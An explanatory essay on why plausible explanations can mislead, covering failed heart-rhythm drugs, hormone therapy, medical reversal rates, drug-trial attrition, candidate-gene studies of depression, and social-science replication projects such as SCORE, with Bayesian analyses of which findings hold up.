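*Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* (Lane and Tinker, 2017) describes a later trial of d-sotalol, a drug that works by a different mechanism. It makes heart cells wait longer before they can fire again. In theory this should stop a circling signal, because the signal keeps running into cells that aren't ready. But 5.0% of the patients on d-sotalol died, compared with 3.1% on placebo, and the investigators stopped that trial early too.

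The number of people the heart-rhythm drugs killed outside the trials is less certain. *Testing Treatments* cites an estimate of tens of thousands of deaths a year in the United States in the late 1980s, more than the number of Americans killed in action in the whole Vietnam War. *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration approval of flecainide* disputes figures of this size. Deaths from coronary disease fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985, before flecainide went on sale, to 110 in 1988, when sales of this class of drug peaked, and 103 in 1990, after sales had collapsed. The paper concludes that this trend rules out even 6,000 extra deaths a year. That conclusion assumes that deaths would otherwise have kept falling at the same pace, but the trend is still a good reason not to repeat the higher estimate as fact.

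### Why mechanistic reasoning misleads

Mechanistic reasoning means inferring that a treatment will work from an account of how the body works. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, collects cases where it failed. An old one is bloodletting, which doctors justified by the theory of humors. A more recent one is the advice of Dr. Benjamin Spock, who wrote a hugely popular book on child care, to put babies to sleep face down. Spock reasoned that a baby lying on its back might vomit, inhale the vomit and die (Aronson, 2016, *When I use a word . . . Mechanisms and evidence*). Parents followed his advice until studies showed that babies are safer on their backs. Wilde (2023), in *The EBM+ movement*, adds grommets, the small tubes that surgeons put in a child's eardrum to equalize the pressure and let fluid drain from the middle ear. Wilde reports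 that doctors now think they don't help.

Howick's most instructive case is hormone replacement therapy, because observational evidence supported it as well as a mechanism. Estrogen appeared to lower fats in the blood, widen blood vessels and reduce clotting, all of which should prevent heart attacks. Researchers had also compared 2,656 women who took hormones with 3,437 who didn't and found lower death rates among the users. But in the early studies, women who didn't take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Since hormones don't prevent murder, the two groups must have differed in other ways. In 2002 a large randomized trial found more heart disease, strokes and breast cancer among women taking the hormones it tested. Some researchers still think that hormones protect the heart if women start them in their fifties, but Howick argues that the trial showed they are likely to harm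 women over 60.

Howick gives two main reasons why such reasoning goes wrong. One is that people rarely know all the relevant mechanisms. Any drug a patient swallows passes through the body's metabolism, and a chart of metabolism from the drug company Roche has 49 explanatory notes, some about steps that nobody has worked out. A drug may therefore set off a process nobody had considered, as the heart drugs apparently did.

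A known mechanism can also behave unpredictably when someone interferes with it. Manfred Hauben and Aronson listed 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are supposed to treat. Drugs for epilepsy, for example, can cause seizures. Howick and colleagues add that biologists discover most mechanisms under controlled laboratory conditions, which may differ from those in a patient. In the laboratory, the herbal remedy St. John's wort increases the activity of enzymes that break down about half of all known drugs, including many steroids. Yet a study of people taking it suggested that their levels of certain steroids didn't fall.

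Wilde shares Trout's worry that a gripping story can stop people investigating, and quotes the philosopher Miriam Solomon's view that mechanistic accounts are usually incomplete but often give "an illusion of a complete, often linear, narrative". The reasoning behind the heart drugs is a fair example, because three of its four steps were right but all four had to be right for the drugs to help patients.

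Howick chose these cases because they were failures, so they don't show how often mechanistic reasoning fails. Mechanistic reasoning has also had great successes, such as insulin. In 1889, researchers found that removing the pancreas made dogs diabetic. Researchers inferred that the pancreas makes something that controls blood sugar, and by 1922 doctors were saving diabetic patients with insulin.

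### Howick's defense of mechanistic reasoning

Many supporters of evidence-based medicine, a movement that ranks evidence by how researchers obtained it, give mechanistic reasoning a very low rank or none. Howick thinks this goes too far and would accept mechanistic reasoning as evidence if it meets two conditions. First, researchers must have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment to the outcome and know how they respond to treatment. Second, the reasoning must allow for these mechanisms being complex and working only some of the time.

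Howick's example is a large goiter, a swelling of the thyroid gland that can press on the windpipe and make it hard to breathe. Clinical studies had shown that radiation treatment shrinks goiters and is generally safe. It follows almost directly that the treatment should help people breathe. Researchers still ran a trial and found that it did. Howick doubts that the trial was ethical.

The goiter example is convincing, but clinical studies had already settled its uncertain parts, leaving only a short inference about something pressing on a tube. It is also hard to know when the first condition holds. Howick and colleagues ask another philosopher how anyone can tell sufficient knowledge of a mechanism from knowledge that only seems sufficient, and the same question applies to them. Many cardiologists in 1985 would presumably have said they knew how the heart drugs worked.

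Demanding a mechanism can also do harm. Doctors resisted Semmelweis's evidence for disinfecting hands partly because they had no theory to explain it. Patients took aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers still don't fully understand how general anesthesia works.

Mechanisms may be more useful for rejecting claims than for accepting them. In July 2000 someone said a prayer for about half of 3,393 patients who had been in the hospital between 1990 and 1996. The trial's report, published in 2001, found that the prayer group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, and that both differences were statistically significant. The prayer could have caused this only by changing the past. Howick argues that the trial's own weaknesses are enough to dismiss it, because deaths, the main outcome, hardly differed, and the researchers may have picked the other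 two outcomes from a longer list. He may be right, but most people would doubt the result before looking for weaknesses, and they would be justified, because by Bayes' rule a very improbable claim needs much stronger evidence than this.

### How often trials overturn established treatments

A medical reversal is a trial finding that an established practice is no better than what it replaced or than a lesser treatment. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, searched the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. They found 3,017 randomized trials of a medical practice and sorted them like this:

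| Result | Trials |
|---|---|
| Tested a new practice | 1,373 |
| Tested an established practice, with a positive or inconclusive result | 1,229 |
| Seemed to reverse an established practice, but a later review disagreed | 19 |
| Reversed an established practice | 396 |

The reported reversal rate is 13%, or 396 of 3,017 trials. But 1,373 of those trials tested new practices and should be excluded, because a trial of a new practice can't reverse an established one. Reversals made up 24% of the remaining 1,644 trials. A stricter count would include only the 209 reversals that a systematic review had confirmed, or 13% of the 1,644.

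Vinay Prasad and colleagues had done a similar count in 2013, covering the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. Of 1,344 articles that tested a medical practice, 981 were about new practices and 363 about established ones:

| | New practices | Established practices |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the alternative | 756 (77%) | 138 (38%) |
| No better, or worse | 165 (17%) | 146 (40%) |
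| Inconclusive | 60 (6%) | 79 (22%) |

Reversals make up 11% of all the articles, 40% of those that examined established practices, and 51% of those that examined established practices and reached a clear result.

Reversals were about as common among all the tests in both studies, at 11% and 13%. The rates among tests of established practices were further apart, at 40% and 24%, because Prasad and colleagues classed 27% of their tests as tests of established practices, while Herrera-Perez and colleagues classed 54% that way. The later team counted a practice as established if doctors used it regularly outside trials, even if it wasn't widespread, and they acknowledge that this definition may be broad. The studies also covered different journals and years, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

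Neither figure is the share of all medical practices that don't work. In Prasad's table, new practices succeed twice as often as established ones. This is probably because journals prefer good news about new treatments and surprising news about old ones, and because researchers choose to test the old treatments that people have begun to doubt, not because untried treatments are twice as good as the ones doctors already use.

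That choice could have a large effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that doctors use 1,000 practices, of which 100 don't work. They doubt 60 of these and 90 of the 900 that do work. If researchers test only the doubted practices, 60 of the 150 trials, or 40%, will be reversals, although only 10% of all the practices don't work. Researchers would never test the other 40 that don't work. If doctors are less likely to doubt treatments with satisfying explanations, the ineffective treatments that researchers miss will tend to be ones with such explanations.

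The two teams also didn't record why doctors had adopted each practice. Herrera-Perez and colleagues say that many practices rest on biological plausibility or on studies without random assignment, but they don't give a number for each. Their rate therefore includes practices adopted because of habit, cost or earlier evidence as well as those adopted because the mechanism was satisfying.

### Why a failed treatment need not mean a false mechanism

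In several of the reversals, the explanation was partly right. Doctors treating bowel cancer that had spread to the liver sometimes gave chemotherapy directly into the liver's artery, so that the tumors would get a higher dose with fewer side effects. In a trial with 290 patients, those given this treatment typically survived 14.7 months, compared with 14.8 for those given chemotherapy through a vein. A later review found that tumors did respond better to chemotherapy through the artery, but patients didn't live longer.

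A treatment can also fail in one group of patients and work in another. Two common antidepressants did no better than a placebo in people with Alzheimer's disease, but this doesn't show that they fail in everyone else. Flecainide is still one of the most effective drugs for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers. Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors wrongly extended the result of CAST to nearly everyone with a damaged heart, including many people unlike those in the trial. But they rely mostly on studies without random assignment, and they consider this evidence too weak to change practice.

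Some trials counted as reversals only failed to show a benefit. One trial of about 161,000 women offered some of them yearly mammograms from around the age of 40. After nearly 11 years, deaths from breast cancer were 17% lower among the women offered mammograms, but the result was compatible with anything from 34% fewer deaths to 4% more. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted this as a reversal of screening for women in their forties. In 2020, after longer follow-up of the same trial, Stephen Duffy and colleagues reported that screening had reduced breast cancer deaths by about 25% in the first ten years. The explanation for why screening should work, that tumors found early are easier to treat, may have been right.

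The share of false mechanisms could be lower than the 24% reversal rate, for the reasons above. It could also be higher, because a treatment can work for a reason other than the accepted one, as London's sewers did.

### Highly cited claims and arguing field by field

Ioannidis, in a second paper from 2005, followed up individual claims instead of established practices. He took 49 clinical studies published between 1990 and 2003 that other papers had cited more than 1,000 times. In 45 of them the researchers claimed that a treatment worked, and he compared each claim with later studies that were larger or better controlled:

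| What later research found | Claims |
|---|---|
| The treatment didn't work, or did harm | 7 (16%) |
| It worked, but much less well | 7 (16%) |
| It worked about as well as claimed | 20 (44%) |
| Nobody had properly tested the claim again | 11 (24%) |

The failure rate is 16% if only outright contradictions count, 31% if exaggerated effects count too, and 41% if untested claims are also left out. Later research contradicted or weakened five of the six claims from studies without random assignment, but only nine of the 39 from randomized trials. Among less-cited articles from the same journals, 33% of tested claims failed. With so few studies, the gap between 33% and 41% could easily be due to chance, so the comparison doesn't show that more influential claims are less reliable.

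Samuel Ruhmkorff, in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, finds some faults in this method. One is that its results depend on the order of publication. If a first study finds that a drug cuts cholesterol by 65% and the next finds 10%, the first claim counts as a failure. If the same two studies appear in the opposite order, the first claim counts as a success, even though the disagreement is just as large.

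He still thinks counts like this are a better basis for pessimism than Laudan's list. He argues that because about 41% of the tested claims in the sample conflicted with later research, we should expect roughly the same of similar claims and be less confident in them. This argument avoids several problems with the pessimistic induction about science as a whole. Articles are easier to count than theories, citations give a rough measure of influence, and the methods hardly changed over the period. Ioannidis also identified likely causes of error, such as small samples. The typical study that failed had 624 participants, compared with 2,165 for those that held up.

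However, the conclusion applies only to influential claims from the first few studies of a medical question. The 41% figure doesn't apply once many trials have accumulated, or to broad explanations such as the germ theory of disease. Ruhmkorff suggests that historians and scientists could do similar counts in other fields, but he denies that these could ever justify distrusting all science, because the counts themselves depend on scientific methods. For example, accepting the 41% figure requires trusting some statistics.

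This approach is much better for judging a new medical claim than using one rate for all of science. But citations measure how much attention a claim received, not how satisfying its explanation was, so Ioannidis's figures are only indirect evidence on whether satisfying explanations are more often wrong.

### Drug candidates

New drugs are closer to a test of explanations. A company rarely spends money on human trials without an account of what the drug does in the body and why that should help, usually with support from experiments on cells and animals. (Attempts to repeat such experiments in cancer research have a poor record of their own.) The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, and two partners followed nearly 10,000 drug programs from 2011 to 2020 and reported in 2021 how many passed each stage:

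| Stage | Share that went on to the next |
|---|---|
| Phase I, mainly tests of safety | 52% |
| Phase II, the first real tests of whether the drug works | 29% |
| Phase III, large trials | 58% |
| Review by regulators | 91% |

Multiplying these gives a success rate of 7.9%, so about 12 of every 13 programs that entered human trials failed. In 2019, Chi Heem Wong and colleagues used other data and a different method and estimated the rate at 13.8%. By either estimate, most explanations of why a new drug should help patients don't lead to an approved drug, which supports the majority claim for this group.

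Not all the failures count against the explanation. Richard Harrison looked at drugs that failed in Phases II and III between 2013 and 2015. Where companies gave a reason, it was lack of effect in about half of the cases, safety in about a quarter, and business reasons in most of the rest. The trial figures also don't support the claim that satisfying explanations are wrong more often than others, because nobody runs trials of drugs chosen without a reason. A chemical picked at random would surely cure a given disease far less than 8% of the time.

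A drug is more likely to succeed in trials when genetic evidence links its target in the body to the disease. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues compared drugs with and without such evidence and found that those with it were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to approval. The advantage was greater when researchers were more certain which gene was responsible.

Genetic evidence probably helps predict which drugs will work because people inherit their versions of a gene largely by chance, which makes inheritance resemble a randomized trial. For example, people born with a faulty version of the gene *PCSK9* have unusually low cholesterol and few heart attacks, and drugs that block the protein the gene makes lower both. Still, if 7% of drugs without genetic support succeed and those with it are 2.6 times as likely to, only about 18% of genetically supported drugs succeed, so most still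 fail.

### Genes chosen because they made sense

Genetics also offers a rare direct comparison between plausible explanations and arbitrary ones. In the 1990s and 2000s, reading a whole genome was too expensive for most studies, so researchers who wanted to know why depression runs in families picked genes that made biological sense. The favorite was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that removes the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. Many antidepressants block this protein, so it seemed reasonable that different versions of the gene would carry different risks of depression. A 2003 paper by Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that one version made people more likely to become depressed after stressful events, and hundreds of studies followed.

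Richard Border and colleagues (2019) tested 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times for links to depression. They wrote down their analysis plan in advance and used samples of between about 62,000 and 443,000 people, far larger than those in the original studies. They tried several definitions of depression, such as a lifetime diagnosis or the severity of current symptoms, and checked whether the genes mattered more for people who had suffered abuse as children or lived in poverty. They found no clear evidence linking any of the well-known variants to depression. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes.

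That last result is especially useful because usually nobody tests the explanations that don't make sense, which leaves nothing to compare the plausible ones with. Here the rest of the genome served as the comparison, with the same people, definitions of depression and statistical tests. The plausible genes did no better and no worse than genes that nobody had picked. True and false candidates seem to have looked plausible about equally often, so by Bayes' rule plausibility was no evidence either way. This counts against both using plausibility as a guide and the claim that satisfying explanations are wrong more often than others.

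This evidence covers only one disorder, and 18 genes are too few to rule out a small advantage. But Emma Johnson and colleagues, including Border, had found much the same in 2017 for 25 genes that researchers had linked to schizophrenia. A few of those genes were indeed connected to the disorder, but many genes that nobody had suspected were more strongly connected.

Plausible genes have held up much better for cholesterol than for depression. When researchers searched the whole genome for variants that affect LDL cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries, they found several genes biochemists already knew about, including the one for the enzyme that statins block. Biochemists had spent decades working out how the body makes and removes cholesterol, but nobody had a comparable account of depression. This fits Trout's concession that the sense of understanding can guide people to the truth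 when they already have a good theory.

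## Replication projects and whether plausible findings hold up better

Border and colleagues compared genes that sounded relevant to depression with genes that didn't. Researchers can make a similar comparison between findings in psychology and the social sciences. Over the past fifteen years, they have tried to replicate hundreds of published studies in these fields by testing the same claims with new or independent data. Other researchers have then examined whether claims that sounded believable, surprising or exciting were more or less likely to hold up.

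### How often findings replicate

In the best-known early project, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies that three leading psychology journals had published in 2008. Ninety-seven of the originals had reported a statistically significant effect, meaning a result so strong that chance would produce it less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) reports that only 35 of those 97 (36%) gave a significant result in the same direction the second time. The average effect, measured as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. *Pandora's Box* reports higher rates for two smaller projects, in which 61% of 18 economics studies and 62% of 21 studies from the journals *Nature* and *Science* replicated.

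SCORE, a much broader project, published its results in April 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals covering business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. With each paper counted once, 49.3% replicated. About 40% showed no clear effect in the replication, and about 10% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one variable that is associated with the other, so the typical effect shrank from about 6% of the variation to 1%.

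The rates by field ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education. But education contributed only 13 papers, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

SCORE's organizers drew their papers at random, but the completed replications were not a random sample because they depended on cost and on who was available. Of 1,500 eligible papers, teams started work on 198 and finished 164. Tyner and colleagues say expensive studies could plausibly replicate either more or less often than cheap ones.

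The rate also depends heavily on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 criteria and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. To see how the criteria can disagree, imagine that a study of 100 people finds a correlation of 0.30, and that a replication with 600 people finds 0.12, with a margin of error running from 0.04 to 0.20. Here is how three of the criteria would judge it:

| Criterion | SCORE papers that met it | Does the imagined study meet it? |
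|---|---|---|
| The two studies combined give a significant result | 74.8% | Yes |
| The new result is significant and in the same direction | 49.3% | Yes |
| The original effect lies within the new study's margin of error | 28.6% | No |

The first criterion is lenient because it includes the original result in the evidence, and journals rarely publish results that aren't significant. The last is strict because a real effect fails it if the effect is smaller than the original study reported. The middle criterion is more useful than the last for judging whether an effect exists at all, though an engineer or a doctor may care a great deal about the size.

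Villaseñor and Nax, in *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates* (2026), compared 31 replication projects and found that rates varied widely between projects and, within a project, with the criterion used. They found no sign that rates had improved over time, and no robust link between rates and field or journal prominence. They also found a pattern that could mean some projects had selectively reported extreme rates.

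Findings in laboratory biology have replicated no better. In 2021 Timothy Errington and colleagues reported on a project to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers on cancer. They finished only 50, from 23 papers, partly because the original papers left out details they needed. Of the positive effects they tested, 40% met at least three of their five criteria for success, and the median effect was 85% smaller than the original. Two industrial laboratories had earlier reported replication rates of only 11% and 25% for landmark findings in cell biology, but the Open Science Collaboration notes that neither laboratory released details of the studies.

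Some findings don't hold up even when researchers reanalyze the original data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarizes two other parts of SCORE that tested this. Researchers repeated the original analysis for 143 papers and got at least roughly the same result for 74%. For each of another 100 papers, at least five analysts examined the original data in whatever way they thought best. Of their analyses, 74% led to the original conclusion, 24% to no clear conclusion or no effect, and 2% to the opposite conclusion.

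### What a replication can and can't show

A replication can fail even though the original claim was true. The new sample may be unrepresentative by chance, or the researchers may make a mistake or unknowingly change something that matters. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behavior that used President Obama in its materials. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which feature of Obama mattered in the original study, and perhaps nobody knows which one did.

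Wilson and Wixted (2023), in *On the Importance of Modeling the Invisible World of Underlying Effect Sizes*, argue that low replication rates are compatible with a mostly true literature. Their model works like this:

1. Psychologists run 1,000 experiments, and half of them test an effect that exists.
2. The experiments are small, so they detect only half of the real effects. That makes 250 true findings.
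3. Of the 500 experiments on effects that don't exist, 5% give a significant result by luck. That makes 25 false findings.
4. Journals publish only the 275 significant results, of which 91% are true.
5. The published effects are too large, because a small experiment reaches significance mainly when luck has exaggerated the effect.
6. Other researchers plan replications big enough to detect an effect of the published size. The real effects are smaller, so the replications detect only 63% of them.

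Under these assumptions, 58% of the published findings replicate, although 91% are true. Wilson and Wixted then also assumed that replications differ from the original experiments in small ways that slightly weaken the effect. This lowered the replication rate to 45%, not far above the 36% that the Open Science Collaboration found.

Wilson and Wixted also checked the model against the replications that had failed. If all of these had tested effects that don't exist, about half should have pointed in the original direction by chance. 73% did, so at least some of the effects were probably real. But this doesn't establish the 91% figure. They assumed that half of the hypotheses were true, because nobody knows the actual share, and that the original researchers hadn't adjusted their analyses to get a significant result. Their model predicts that 85% of the failures should have pointed in the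 original direction, which suggests that it somewhat overestimates how reliable the original studies were.

SCORE's replications were larger, with a median sample of 545 people, but they probably missed some real effects too. A sample that size would give a significant result almost every time if the true correlation were 0.25, but only about 65% of the time if it were 0.10.

*Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, September 2026), a reanalysis of the SCORE data, concludes that one original study and one replication, at their usual sizes, often don't provide enough information to say whether a finding has replicated. The reanalysis also combined each pair of studies, using methods that correct for bias in the original. Depending on the method, the combined evidence was strong enough to reject the hypothesis of no effect for 59.2% to 81.3% of the pairs. But the combined estimates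 were much closer to the replication's effect than to the original one. So more of the effects may exist than the 49.3% suggests, but they are much weaker than the original papers reported.

A successful replication doesn't show that the explanation of the finding is right. Tyner and colleagues point out that the original study and the replication can share a flaw, such as a bad measure or a hidden difference between the groups, and so give the same misleading result. Repeating the early studies of hormone replacement therapy, for example, would probably have made the hormones look protective again, because the women who took them would still have differed from those who didn't.

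### Surprising findings and plausible ones

The Open Science Collaboration recorded how surprising each original finding was, and the more surprising ones replicated less often (a correlation of −0.24). If half of the findings had been surprising and half not, a correlation of that strength would mean that about 24% of the surprising findings replicated, compared with 48% of the others.

With only 97 studies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.42 to −0.05. The strength of the original evidence predicted replication slightly better. Findings with lower P values, which are less easily explained by chance, replicated more often (a correlation of −0.33), as did findings with larger effects (0.30). The importance of the finding and the experience of the original team made little difference.

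Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers tested plausibility more directly in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020). They gave 233 people without a PhD in psychology short descriptions of 27 studies and asked whether each would replicate. Other teams had already repeated the studies, and 14 had replicated. People who saw only the descriptions were right 59% of the time, only slightly better than the 52% they would have scored by always answering "yes". People who also learned the strength of the original evidence were right 67% of the time.

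The group's judgments were more informative when most people agreed. In a synopsis of the preprint, *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social Science Studies Replicate*, Hoogeveen and colleagues sort the studies by how confident people were, on average, that they would replicate:

| Group's judgment | Studies | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Most people expected it to replicate | 10 | 9 |
| People disagreed or were unsure | 13 | 5 |
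| Most people expected it to fail | 4 | 0 |

These figures include the people who had been told about the evidence, so they aren't a pure test of plausibility. The one trusted finding that failed was the seemingly commonsense claim that people feel worse about their own lives after comparing themselves with someone everybody likes and respects. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*, participants were also too optimistic overall, which gives some support to the overconfidence claim.

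*The Psychologist*, a British magazine, discusses the same experiment and gives an example of an implausible finding. A 2012 study reported that looking at a picture of Rodin's statue *The Thinker* made people less religious. After it failed to replicate, its lead author called it "outright silly". But the magazine also points out that many real discoveries seemed ridiculous at first.

#### Why surprising findings would fail more often

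In an earlier paper, *The Prior Odds of Testing a True Effect* (2018), Wilson and Wixted explained such failures by applying Bayes' rule to claims that were improbable beforehand. Take experiments that detect 80% of real effects and give a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect:

| Chance that the effect was real before the experiment | Chance that it is real after a significant result |
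|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 1% | 14% |

In every row, a significant result multiplies the odds by 16, but an improbable claim starts with such low odds that it may still be improbable afterward. Wilson and Wixted give the example of an experiment that seems to show that extrasensory perception exists. Someone who thought it extremely unlikely might reasonably now think it very unlikely, and should still expect a replication to fail.

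A surprising finding is roughly one that people thought improbable beforehand. If people's expectations about human behavior had nothing to do with the truth, surprising findings would replicate as often as any others. They replicated less often, so those expectations seem to be somewhat informative.

Wilson and Wixted used the same idea to explain why findings in cognitive psychology, which covers subjects such as memory and attention, replicated more often than those in social psychology. In the Open Science Collaboration's project, the rates were 50% and 25% respectively. Wilson and Wixted estimated that social psychologists had tested fewer true hypotheses, perhaps because they place more value on risky ideas that would be important if true. They don't think this is a mistake, because a field that tests only safe ideas will have a high replication rate but may discover very little.

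Wilson and Wixted based their estimate on how often a replication pointed in the opposite direction from the original. If an effect doesn't exist, a replication will point the opposite way half the time, so they doubled the share of reversals to estimate the share of nonexistent effects. About 25% of the social psychology results reversed, which would mean half the effects didn't exist. A 2026 blog post, *Wilson and Wixted’s False False-Positive Rates*, objects that weak studies of real effects can reverse too. If every effect were real but each study had only a 10% chance of detecting it, about 25% of the results would still reverse.

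This objection is correct, so nobody knows how many false hypotheses social psychologists test. The gap between social and cognitive psychology could also come from their methods. Cognitive psychologists more often test the same person under every condition, which makes an effect easier to detect with few participants. The objection doesn't affect the arithmetic in the table, though, or the lay judgments, which didn't depend on reversals.

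Plausibility was therefore a better guide here than in the search for genes that affect depression, where it was no help. One possible reason is that people have a lifetime's experience of how people behave but none of what a serotonin transporter gene does. This would fit Trout's view that the sense of understanding is a guide to truth only for people who already have a good theory of the subject, if everyday knowledge of other people counts as a good theory.

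### Findings that appeal to an audience

A finding can appeal to people without being plausible. In 2008 Lawrence Williams and John Bargh reported that people who had briefly held a cup of hot coffee judged a stranger's personality to be warmer than did people who had held iced coffee. Few would have predicted this, but the explanation, that the mind builds its idea of a warm person on the physical sensation of warmth, is very satisfying. In 2019 Christopher Chabris and colleagues repeated the experiment with about three times as many people and found no effect.

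The coffee finding was striking. People wanted to hear about it, partly because they hadn't expected it, and its explanation was easy to turn into a good story. But a finding can be plausible and dull, such as the finding that more sleep improves memory. Evidence that plausible findings hold up better therefore doesn't show that striking or well-told ones do, and research on media coverage, citations and writing style mostly suggests that they hold up worse.

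#### Media coverage

Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, found that psychology papers with more media attention were less likely to replicate. They covered more than 14,000 papers from a 20-year period, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Machine learning model has the potential to scale up replication research*. That is too many studies to repeat, so they trained a computer model on the text of a few hundred studies that others had already tried to replicate, and used it to estimate how likely each of the other papers was to replicate.

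The large number of papers makes the result look firmer than it is. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, point out that the model was trained on only 388 studies, some entered twice, and that its estimates varied with writing style. If journalists prefer papers written in a lively style and the model gives such papers low scores, media coverage would correlate with low scores even if the findings were no less reliable.

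*Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* compared 156 studies that newspapers had covered with later meta-analyses, which combine all the studies on a question. The meta-analyses agreed with 49% of the 156 studies. They agreed with only 34% of the 53 studies that were the first on their subject, compared with 56% of the rest. Much of the problem with news coverage may therefore be that the first study on a subject is both the most newsworthy and the least tested.

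#### Citations

Scientists signal their interest in a finding by citing it. In 2021 the economists Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared the citations of 80 studies from the replication projects in psychology, economics, and *Nature* and *Science*. Times Higher Education reported that the papers that failed to replicate received 16 more citations a year than those that replicated. Among papers from *Nature* and *Science*, the gap was 38 to 44 citations a year.

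Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journal reviewers demand less evidence when a result is more interesting, according to UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis*. This trade-off could produce Berkson's paradox, in which interesting published findings are less reliable than dull ones. Wilson and Wixted offer an explanation that doesn't require reviewers to lower their standards. In their account, an implausible claim becomes influential when it passes a statistical test, because people then consider it scientifically supported, but it is still likely to be false because it was improbable to begin with. Both explanations could be right. If reviewers are the cause, interesting papers should contain weaker evidence than dull ones in the same journals, which researchers could check.

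Other researchers have disputed the result. The blog post *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024) quotes Carol Ting, who objects that the comparison seems to treat every replication without a significant result as proof that the original finding was false. The Open Science Collaboration had warned against that inference. The largest gap also came from 21 papers, eight of which failed to replicate, so one or two very famous failures could have produced much of it.

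Studies of other papers have found no such link. Stephan Lewandowsky and Klaus Oberauer, in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (2020), found that citations didn't predict whether a psychology study would replicate, and Wu and colleagues also found no relation. Ioannidis's comparison of highly cited and less-cited medical studies was also inconclusive. Overall, highly cited findings seem neither much more nor much less likely to replicate.

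Researchers also disagree about how much a paper's citations fall after it fails to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found almost no change. But Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers for longer and estimated that citations fell by an average of 14%, and that the drop grew over time. Either way, researchers keep citing most of these findings.

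#### Wording

*The Language of (Non)replicable Social Science*, by Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues, examines how researchers wrote up 299 studies in psychology and behavioral economics, 42% of which had replicated. The team first used a model to predict replication from facts about each study, such as its subject, sample size, P value and authors. Given one study that had replicated and one that hadn't, the model ranked the replicated one higher about 70% of the time. Adding the text of the studies raised this to 72.5%, a small gain that appeared in only 70% of the random divisions of the data used to check it.

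In Herzenstein and colleagues' analysis, studies that replicated used more numbers and quantities, longer sentences and more words expressing certainty, such as "all" and "total". Those that failed to replicate were vaguer and more positive, with more use of "we" and of words such as "strong", "best" and "showed". They also tended to follow the usual shape of a story, setting the scene, building up a conflict and then resolving it. Herzenstein and colleagues think that researchers may be partly aware of which of their studies are weak and try harder to persuade readers of those.

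If so, the difference should also appear between studies by the same authors. Six papers in the collection contained one study that had replicated and one that hadn't. Of the 26 features of wording that differed noticeably within these papers, 20 differed in the same direction as in the full set, but six papers are too few for a statistical test. The researchers also hadn't preregistered their analysis, and they examined dozens of features, so a few would have seemed to matter by chance. The evidence on story shape is especially thin, since only one of its two main elements, the build-up of conflict, was statistically significant.

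The result for certainty is also a reason not to treat persuasive writing in general as a bad sign. Readers presumably find a confident, detailed account more convincing than a vague one, and in this sample they would have been right.

None of these studies asked people how satisfying they found the explanation of a result, so surprise, media coverage and story shape are only proxies for satisfaction. Because SCORE's data are public, researchers could ask readers to rate the explanations in its 164 papers without telling them which had replicated. If 60% of the less satisfying half and 40% of the more satisfying half had replicated, comparing the two halves would detect the difference about 73% of the time.

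### Forecasting which findings will replicate

Researchers who know a field seem to predict replications better than laypeople do. Their predictions can be collected in a prediction market, where people trade a contract that pays $1 if a study replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 70 cents means the traders give the study about a 70% chance. Herzenstein and colleagues compared the final prices for 99 studies with the predictions of their own model. The correlation was 0.62 when the model used the text as well as the facts about each study, and 0.51 when it used only the facts. The traders may therefore have noticed, knowingly or not, some of the same features of the writing that the model used.

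SCORE collected forecasts from groups of people who discussed each claim before judging it, and from people who traded in a market. The Center for Open Science reports that the groups were right 76% of the time and the markets 78%, using whichever scoring method worked best. About half of SCORE's claims replicated, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The lay participants in Hoogeveen's experiment were right 59% or 67% of the time, but they judged different claims, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

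These forecasts make the high failure rate harder to excuse, because if experts can often tell which findings will fail, the information was available when the journals accepted the papers. Readers also don't have to give every published finding the same 50% chance of replicating. Tyner and colleagues say the problem is overconfidence, not failure to replicate as such. A field that explores unlikely ideas should expect many of them to fail, and this does little harm if everyone treats its new findings as uncertain.

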